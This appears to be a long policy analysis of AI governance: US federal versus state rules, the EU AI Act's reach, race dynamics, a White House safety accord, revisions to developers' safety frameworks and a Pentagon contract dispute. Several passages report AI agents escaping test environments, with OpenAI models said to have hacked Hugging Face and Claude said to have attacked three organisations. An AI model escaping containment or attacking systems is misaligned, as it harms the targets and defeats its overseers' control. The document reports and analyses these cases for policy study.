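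One clear advantage of the federal bill over the state laws is that it measures a developer's size partly by spending. It defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over three years. This would cover well-funded companies whose revenue is too low to meet the states' test. But a developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $900 million on AI over three years would move from the top state category to the lightest federal one.

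#### The case for state rules

The simplest argument for leaving state AI laws in place is that California's law already applies, while Congress has only drafts. Every federal proposal since 2025 has failed or stalled. The state laws offer limited protection, though, because they mostly require developers to document how they manage catastrophic risks and to report what goes wrong. A regulator can punish a company more easily for hiding an incident than for having a weak plan.

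Whistleblower protection is an exception, because it gives employees a right they can use themselves. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the July bill for dropping the June draft's version. The protections in California and Illinois would probably survive the bill, since they fall outside its three areas, but an employee in a state without such a law might have no protection.

Fiefia defends the states as "laboratories of democracy" that can try out different rules and give Congress examples to build on. But the three state laws are too similar to test much. Their reporting deadlines do differ, so after a few years regulators could check whether reports filed within 72 hours are less accurate or more useful than those filed within 15 days. Regulators would learn more from Illinois's audits, but these begin only in 2028, and a federal ceiling enacted before then would end the trial before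 it produced any results.

States also put pressure on Congress, and here the evidence is stronger. The 2025 moratorium offered no federal safety rules. The June draft copied most of its duties from the states, the July bill switched from California's deadline to the one in New York and Illinois, and the November summary would let stricter state laws survive. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, likewise said in May that pre-emption gets harder the longer Congress waits. Other changes may also have influenced Congress. In the week the FRONTIER Act was introduced, one of its sponsors, Erin Houchin, cited an advanced AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The November summary came after an election that gave Trahan's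 party control of both chambers.

Expectations about the outcome already affect what states and companies do. A legislature that expects a federal floor has good reason to pass strict rules, because they would last, but one that expects a ceiling may not think the effort worthwhile. A developer that expects a ceiling also has less reason to prepare for audits in Illinois. Fiefia, who won a seat in the Utah Senate this year, plans to bring his bill back in the coming session. Utah could not enforce the core of it under the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Under a federal floor with the same 72-hour deadline, the bill's safety-plan requirements could stand if they were at least as strict as the federal ones, but the federal deadline would replace the bill's 15-day one.

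## How one jurisdiction's rules push others' up or down

A rule can lose its practical effect because of a decision in a jurisdiction with no authority over it. The European Union cannot override an American law in the way that Congress can override a state's, but a company that wants European customers may find it cheaper to follow the EU's rules everywhere. A government that fears losing its AI industry may also loosen its rules because a rival has looser ones.

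### How European rules reach other countries

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, named the upward push on other jurisdictions' rules the Brussels effect. She gives five conditions for it to occur. The jurisdiction must have a market too large for companies to abandon, and the staff and legal powers to enforce its rules. Its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, and must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Companies must also find it costly to make one version of a product for that market and another for everyone else.

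Suppose a company earns 100 a year worldwide, 20 of it in the EU. Making its product comply with EU rules costs 5, and maintaining a separate EU version costs another 4. If the company sells the compliant version everywhere, it loses 3 outside the EU because some customers there prefer the old one.

| What the company does | What it earns |
|---|---|
| Leaves the EU | 80 |
| Sells a separate version in Europe | 91 |
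| Sells the compliant version everywhere | 92 |

The EU's rule therefore spreads. If the loss outside Europe were 6 instead of 3, the company would keep two versions and the rule would not spread beyond the EU. A hostile government elsewhere could cause this by making the compliant version harder to sell there. If compliance cost 18 instead of 5, the company would leave Europe, so a stricter rule does not always spread further.

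Bradford distinguishes this de facto effect, in which companies change their products, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why governments copy the EU's rules. A government may think the rules are good, encounter them in international negotiations, want to spare companies that already comply from having to follow a second set, or hope for better trade terms.

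Siegmann and Anderljung wrote when the AI Act was still a proposal, and they expected companies to apply parts of it worldwide and other governments to copy parts of it. They thought companies would be most likely to apply the rules worldwide to some "high-risk" systems. The Act defines this category by use, and they estimated that it made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They saw medical devices and some software for managing workers as strong candidates, and credit scoring as a weaker one because its markets are more regional. They considered China more likely than the United States to copy the law, since China had copied European laws before.

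Four years later, nobody can check the main forecast because the EU's high-risk duties still do not apply. There is also little evidence on whether other jurisdictions copy the EU's rules. Colorado's 2024 act also singled out high-risk systems, but the state replaced it before it took effect. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems. The best test available now is the duties for general-purpose models, including frontier models, that EU legislators added to the 2022 proposal.

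### Frontier models and the five conditions

Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

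The EU's market of 450 million consumers seems large enough to keep AI developers from leaving over its AI Act. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but it stayed. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral among the signatories of a voluntary code that companies can use to show compliance. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign, but the Act binds all of these companies.

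Regulatory capacity is more doubtful. The Commission has strong powers on paper. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its provider (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. But the Commission's AI Office has only 145 staff, according to Soares, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

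The EU's rules are stricter than American state laws in most respects. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, and none of those states can keep a model off the market as the Commission can. But New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is sometimes tighter than the EU code's, which ranges from two to 15 days depending on the kind of incident. Where a state's rule is already as strict as the EU's or stricter, the EU's rule cannot raise standards there through a Brussels effect.

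The Act meets that condition because consumers cannot easily leave Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung instead ask whether customers keep buying when compliance makes a product more expensive or worse. Most customers of the best models probably would, because few alternatives match them. But a business that only needs a good model could download one from a developer that ignores the Act.

How easily a company can vary its product between jurisdictions depends on what the rule requires. Training a frontier model costs so much that hardly any company would train a second one for Europe, so a rule that changes how a company trains or tests a model affects every user. Readers anywhere can also see a training summary published for the European Commission. Labels, notices and content filters are easier to vary by location. Siegmann and Anderljung thought there was only a modest chance that firms would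 apply the EU's labels for AI content elsewhere. A company can also delay a product's release in Europe or not release it there at all. In 2024 Meta withheld models from Europe that handle images as well as text, citing unpredictable regulation.

So far there is little proof that the AI Act has changed any frontier developer's conduct worldwide. Several developers published safety frameworks before the Act required them, and California now requires them too, so a published framework does not show which law prompted it. Compliance within the EU is also patchy. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent formal questions to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of these companies may still have time, since the deadline for models on the market before August 2025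 is August 2027.

### The case for winning first and regulating later

Fear of falling behind can push a jurisdiction's rules down. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the underlying belief the Regulation Sacrifice. Its holders think every month gained in AI development adds more to national security than oversight could add by reducing risk, so a government should postpone regulation until rivals can no longer catch up. Backers of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China.

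Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, sees a weaker version in China. The government's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the blanket licensing in an earlier draft but kept security assessments and strict content controls. Beijing does not publish its internal deliberations, so Abiri infers the motive from official statements and successive drafts.

Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a lead gained by deregulating lasts, oversight takes enough time to matter in the race, and coming first makes a country safer than careful development would.

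#### How long a lead lasts

Abiri's figures come mainly from Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024 the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

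Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, openly released models, leaks and researchers who change employers. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in about two years. But the benchmarks probably exaggerate how far the gap closed. When the best models get close to full marks on a test, their scores can differ only slightly, even if one is much better at harder work. Part of the catching up may also come from distilling American models.

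RAND's race game shows why it matters how long a lead lasts. In the earlier example, where coming first was worth 10 and coming second 2, a country gained 2 by accelerating alone. If the loser catches up within months, coming second might be worth 8, and the gain falls to 0.5. A loss of 1 from shared danger would then be enough to make accelerating alone a bad choice.

#### Whether oversight slows development

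Abiri argues that good regulation can speed companies up. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. The median US review of a new drug took 26.6 months before a 1992 law reformed the process, and about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. A meta-analysis of 58 studies linked environmental regulation to innovation.

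These cases show that a regulator can do its work faster, but not that companies move faster with a regulator than without one. Drug companies would launch products sooner if nobody reviewed them. Abiri concedes that bad rules can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

Abiri's evidence from China also shows that the claim that oversight takes little time does not hold for every kind of oversight. To show that Chinese developers do face regulation, Abiri notes that security checks held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months. If leads last only months, such a delay could use up an entire lead. Abiri's argument therefore depends on the claim that short leads are worth little. The claim that oversight takes little time holds much better for the American state laws, which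 require plans and reports.

#### Whether coming first buys security

In the near term, Abiri expects deregulation to make AI-made disinformation and cyberattacks easier, since it removes liability for harm and duties to disclose where content comes from. Over a few years, it would remove checks that stop small groups from using AI to make biological weapons. In the long run, it would reward whoever deploys a system that nobody can control. Because capabilities spread, if a country develops dangerous ones quickly, its adversaries also get them sooner.

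The strongest reply is that a small lead may grow. Abiri cites a 2018 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which argued that AI leadership brings compounding advantages that rivals cannot overcome. If better AI speeds up research on the next generation, a six-month lead could become decisive, and coming second in the RAND game would be worth almost nothing. Falling behind an authoritarian government might then be irreversible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries who do not share American values.

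A lead might also make it easier to be cautious later. Askell and colleagues note that in a race without a finishing line, the further ahead the front-runner is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. Someone who takes the danger of AI seriously could therefore favour racing now, so that a responsible country has time to slow down when the risks are greatest.

That plan depends on the leader slowing down, and deregulation would remove the rules that might force it to. In the Fudenberg and Koh model, a larger lead makes slowing down harder to justify, because the leader has more to lose when others catch up. The reply is most convincing against a pause by one country alone, which could leave the danger in place and change only who controls it. It is a weak objection to duties that take a developer a few days' work. Amodei made the argument in 2023, but by September 2026 he was calling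 for slower development.

### Why bank rules tightened and taxes on interest fell

Competition between jurisdictions does not always lower standards. In *Regulatory Competition and International Co-operation* (1997), the political scientists Philipp Genschel and Thomas Plümper compared two areas of finance. In the 1980s governments worried that strict rules on bank capital, which absorbs losses, would put their own banks at a disadvantage, and that taxing interest at source would drive savings abroad. They raised capital standards together but failed to agree on a tax.

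American and British regulators agreed on a common capital standard in January 1987 and suggested they might apply it to foreign banks in their markets. Japan soon joined them, and in 1988 the main financial powers settled on the Basel accord, which required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Germany introduced a 10% tax on interest at the start of 1989. Savers moved money to Luxembourg, and Germany abolished the tax that July. Luxembourg, Britain and others blocked a European Commission proposal for a common 15% tax.

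The difference came from how each new participant changed the position of those still outside. Suppose a bank earns 10 in each of ten countries, and holding more capital would cost it 15. If one country excludes weak banks, the bank loses 10 by staying weak and does not change. If two countries exclude them, it loses 20 and raises its capital, and every further country strengthens the pressure. With the interest tax, staying out becomes more profitable as more countries join. If each country that adopts the tax drives savings worth 2 to an untaxed centre, the centre gains 2 from the first country and 18 once nine have joined.

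An AI rule may resemble either case, depending on what it regulates. A condition for selling in a large market works like the capital standard, because a developer that ignores it loses customers, and loses more with each country that adopts the rule. A rule on where companies may train models or run experiments works more like the tax, because data centres and researchers can move, and other governments gain by receiving them. The AI Act mainly sets conditions for selling in the European market and has an exemption for research, so it should withstand foreign competition better than a limit on training in Europe would.

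### What the EU has loosened and what it has kept

The AI Act took effect in stages. In November 2025, before the stage covering high-risk systems began, the Commission proposed changing the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records Parliament's approval of the package on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announced the member states' final approval on 29 June.

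| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start under the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |
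| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The omnibus also removes machinery from the Act's direct scope, so the Commission will set AI requirements under machinery law instead. It also allows the Commission to limit the Act where other product laws already impose similar duties. Companies with up to 750 employees and €150 million in revenue get lighter paperwork, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*.

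Parliament and the member states also tightened parts of the Commission's proposal. They cut the proposed extra time for marking AI content from six months to three. De Smedt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus On AI*, adds that they restored a duty to register systems that providers themselves consider exempt from the high-risk rules, and a strict limit on using sensitive personal data to look for bias.

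Officials gave two reasons for the delay. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the rules should wait until technical standards and guidance were ready, and denied that the EU was backing down, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The Council presented the package as a step towards a more competitive Europe. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich told The Decoder that the delay was inevitable because companies could not practically have met the original date. The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the high-risk duties are excessive, criticises the changes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) as more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time.

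Missing standards explain the postponement well, but concern about competitiveness better explains the relief for mid-sized companies and the change for machinery. The omnibus is therefore a partial case of competitive drift. Lawmakers loosened duties with foreign rivals in mind, but they also added a prohibition and left the duties for frontier developers unchanged. Those duties fall mainly on American companies because Europe has few frontier developers, whereas many European firms build or use high-risk systems. This may explain the different treatment as well as any difference in danger does.

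### American pressure and the first investigations

Washington has pressed the EU to loosen its digital rules, mostly the Digital Markets Act on competition and the Digital Services Act on online content rather than the AI Act. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened to use "every tool at its disposal" and named European companies that benefit from the American market, including Mistral, SAP and Spotify, according to TechRadar's *EU gears up for even more tough tech enforcement in 2026*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, compared the rules to a tariff on American companies that could affect US tariffs, as The Indian Express' *Europe worries about another Trump blowup, this one on tech* (2026) reported. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had hinted that lower duties on European steel and aluminium would depend on looser digital rules, according to Mondaq's *The EU’s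 Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*.

In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, and on 24 July he announced an investigation of its trade practices, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). Of the five conditions, such threats affect the one about market size. A jurisdiction can use access to its market as leverage only while other governments cannot do the same in return, and the United States is a very large market for European goods.

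The threats have not stopped the Commission from enforcing the rules on frontier models. Its powers took effect on schedule nine days after Trump's announcement, and its formal questions of 29 August also covered safety, security and outside testing. In October it asked Anthropic and OpenAI about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations.

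The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December but may wait until January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* (4 December 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

On frontier models, the record fits rules being pushed up better than rules being pushed down. The EU has kept its duties, the largest developers except Meta have signed at least part of the code, and none of these developers has left the EU market. This is weak evidence for a full Brussels effect, because the Commission has not yet fined anyone under these duties and companies have not clearly changed what they do outside Europe. The EU's high-risk rules have moved downward, before they could influence anyone abroad.

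The two investigations could extend the EU's influence to pre-release testing, where much of the race takes place. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission will not apply the rules during tests, but that they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the courts accept the Commission's reading, a developer in California would have a reason to secure all its test environments to a European standard, because it could not build a separate environment for models that might escape to Europe.

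## Developers' own safety promises under pressure from rivals, buyers and governments

California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to publish a safety framework but let them decide most of its content. Developers wrote the first such frameworks voluntarily, and in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace parts of the rules in California, New York and the EU to those early documents. A company can rewrite its voluntary promises without a vote by any legislature.

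### From the 2023 commitments to the White House accord

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia, joined in September. Among other things, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, to share information about risks, to protect their models from theft and to develop ways of marking AI-made content. The promises covered only models more powerful than those then available. The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect.

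That October Biden made part of this mandatory with an executive order requiring anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. By then the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but had not finished it, so regular reporting had not begun.

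No federal rule on testing replaced the order for 17 months, but some of the practice continued. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let a government institute test their models before release, and they kept working with it after the Trump administration renamed it. They were among the companies most willing to accept testing, so their conduct is a poor guide to what others did.

In June 2026 Trump restored a weaker version of the review, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Under the new order, developers can choose to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. The order gives officials 30 days with each model, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

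Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. Pressure for binding rules grew, and on 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had begun thinking about it at the state dinner for Xi the week before, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that he circulated a draft and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it among the lunch guests.

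The accord fits on one page and describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and has any faults corrected.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
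4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Besides Zuckerberg and Huang, the signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI now belongs to SpaceX. The Hindustan Times reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had joined the first group in 2023. Without them, the accord has a gap in coverage, because it is meant for companies that deploy frontier models as well as those that train them, and both companies sell other developers' models to businesses.

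The accord also covers fewer subjects than the 2023 commitments. It does not address marking AI content or protecting models from theft, and it does not require tests before release. But its provisions for an outside auditor and a board committee are firmer than anything the companies promised in 2023. The signatories also promised to keep the four layers whether or not a law requires them, whereas the earlier promises were to last only until regulation arrived. Nobody formally cancelled the 2023 commitments, so on paper the accord is a case of layering, but in practice the administration now measures companies against the accord alone.

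The signatories set no dates in September, but they set them on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| What each signatory has undertaken | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
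| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum company standards for the controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee on compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies have agreed when to hire auditors but have not set a deadline for the audits. On the board meeting, they promised only to "aim", according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

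### If a signatory breaks the accord

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties, complaints procedure or rules on leaving. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies were already taking some of the measures in some form. This makes a flagrant breach less likely, but it also means the accord may change little.

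Other laws could still apply to a signatory that lies. If a company has no auditor on 1 January and admits it, the company has broken a promise to the president and may be embarrassed. If it falsely announces that an auditor is checking its models, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the announcement as a deceptive business practice. The commission is already investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive conduct, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

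A large developer that writes the four layers into its published safety framework faces a sharper risk under California's SB 53, which forbids materially false statements about compliance with the framework and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can still legally drop a safeguard.

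Rivals will learn little about one another from the accord. They can see whether a company has announced a plan for its controls by the end of the year, but the auditors will report to the company's own board. Models of pacing suggest that competitors hold back only when each can see what the others are doing. An audit that stays inside the company may well improve its safety without giving rivals more reason to trust it.

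The quality of the audits is also uncertain because there is no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard notes. Each company will choose its own auditor and presumably pay for it. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and California enacted laws in October creating a process to validate AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the signatories use auditors validated in California, state law would supply some of the rigour that the federal accord lacks.

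### What the companies' policies allow when a rival is careless

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a policy for catastrophic risks that makes the company's conduct depend partly on what its rivals do.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

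The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend some safeguards to the whole industry. Whether Google itself adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Google reasons that such safeguards do society much less good if only one company applies them. For example, securing one dangerous model achieves little if anyone can download an equally dangerous one for free.

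Anthropic has twice rewritten the clause that lets it loosen its restrictions. The first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, allowed it when a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), however, still committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards, and this remained the main commitment until early 2026.

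The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. About the industry's part it states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One measure that moved to that side is protection against theft by the best-equipped governments. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model, one that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or that comes with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress:

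- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

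In the policy, Anthropic does not promise to delay when the race is close and one competitor is careless, or when it cannot tell whether this is the case. That is probably the most common situation in a race, and the one where a delay would hurt the company most. A revision in April 2026 made clear that Anthropic might pause in such a case anyway, and the current text says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

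| Policy | Where the company starts | What a careless rival changes | What a careful rival changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Full requirements | OpenAI may lower them, on four conditions | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Full set of measures, some as advice to the industry | Google may not adopt some of them | Google has more reason to adopt them |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Full requirements | Anthropic might lower them | Nothing |
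| Anthropic, 2026 | Modest requirements | Nothing | Anthropic promises to match, on conditions |

Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's new policy starts low and rises if others are strict, whereas the old one started high and fell if others were lax. The starting point matters even when developers' aims are the same. Two developers that each intend to be as careful as the other will both stay strict if they start with strict safeguards, because neither sees a reason to loosen them. If they start with modest safeguards and each waits for evidence that the other has gone further, both stay modest.

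The two policies also place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI may not loosen its rules until it establishes that a rival is careless, while Anthropic need not tighten its rules until it establishes that its rivals are careful or far behind. Companies cannot easily see into one another's unreleased models, and when the evidence is unclear, OpenAI stays under its stricter rule and Anthropic under its weaker one.

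A company can also loosen a promise by redefining what triggers it. The strictest parts of Anthropic's policy apply only if AI has greatly accelerated AI research. In July 2026 Anthropic said it would not consider this threshold crossed if AI tools were dramatically speeding up research but overall progress was constant or slowing for other reasons. It explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and has been hard to define. The explanation is reasonable, but under the revised wording a company could owe much of its progress to AI without triggering the strictest parts of the policy.

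### How one release could loosen three policies

In a hypothetical example, an outsider scores three developers' safeguards from 0 to 10, giving A a 6, B an 8 and C a 9. B has a clause like OpenAI's, and C has one like Google DeepMind's, which sets no minimum level. Then A releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score only 4.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| A releases its model | 4 | 8 | 9 |
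| B adjusts but stays above A | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| C sees that the field has not followed it | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Only A has broken its policy. The decline can stop here because B must stay more protective than the company it is responding to, so B can lower its safeguards after a rival does but cannot become the least protective of the three. Safeguards fall further only if A or C goes below 4, which would let B go lower too. If all three had B's condition, a decline could start only if one of them broke its policy outright.

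OpenAI's condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose one company's release creates a 2% chance of a severe disaster each year, and a rival's adjustment in response would add 0.2 percentage points. The rival could honestly conclude that this was not a meaningful increase, since the first company had already caused most of the danger. But if ten companies reasoned the same way, together they would add another 2 points and double the risk. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic's old escape clause would similarly have given the company an incentive to argue that its extra contribution to the risk was small even when it was not.

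The chain is hypothetical, but companies have changed their policies in ways that would allow it. OpenAI added its clause in 2025, and Anthropic broadened its own in 2024 and withdrew its commitment to pause in 2026. These changes do not show that a company released a dangerous model with weaker safeguards because a rival had done so first. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, and in 2026 it still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The promise Anthropic withdrew was about future models, and according to Williams and Freund, the company did not lower any protection already in place.

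Anthropic also justified its new policy partly by what rivals might do, without claiming to be reacting to something a rival had done. The policy describes a future in which one developer pauses, others continue without strong protection, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. An Anthropic executive was blunter, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Company representatives also gave reasons unrelated to rivals. They said the old policy gave the company a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it was burdensome, and that no one could yet achieve the highest level of security the policy pointed towards.

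So Anthropic's revision resembles the first step of competitive drift, except that the company anticipated its rivals' conduct rather than citing it. Any second step depends on the other companies. Eleven had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, many modelled on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund fear that some will use the revision as an excuse to weaken theirs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. He reports that many outsiders think the company broke its word.

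Williams and Freund end up more favourable than they began. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company would abandon when it mattered. They also value what Anthropic added: a public report on overall risk every three to six months, a list of safety goals against which it will grade itself, and a promise to make a serious effort to match any rival's better safeguard of similar cost. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, the power to approve who reviews the risk reports. Still, even a promise that a company is unlikely to keep can have some effect, because breaking it in public would draw regulators' attention. Williams and Freund concede that Anthropic would attract less attention by stating in a risk report that the danger is too high and that it is going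 ahead anyway.

### When the buyer sets the terms

In early 2026 the US defence department showed how a large customer can displace a developer's limits without changing any law. In July 2025 it had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

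The department argued that the law already forbade the abuses Anthropic feared and that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions. Amodei replied that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and browsing without a warrant, for example, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also considered current models too unreliable to control weapons alone. The two sides disagreed less about what the military planned to do than about who would have the final say if its plans changed.

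Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. It refused, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the defence department six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label could prevent defence contractors from using Claude in their military work, threatening far more business than the contract was worth.

Rival developers did not take the same position as Anthropic. xAI had already accepted the department's terms for classified work. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but Sam Altman said the contract reflected the same two limits, and OpenAI kept control of the safety software around its models. After criticism, OpenAI and the department added wording that barred intentional surveillance of people in the United States. Google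 reportedly accepted similar terms in April. Several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a letter asking their employers to stand with Anthropic.

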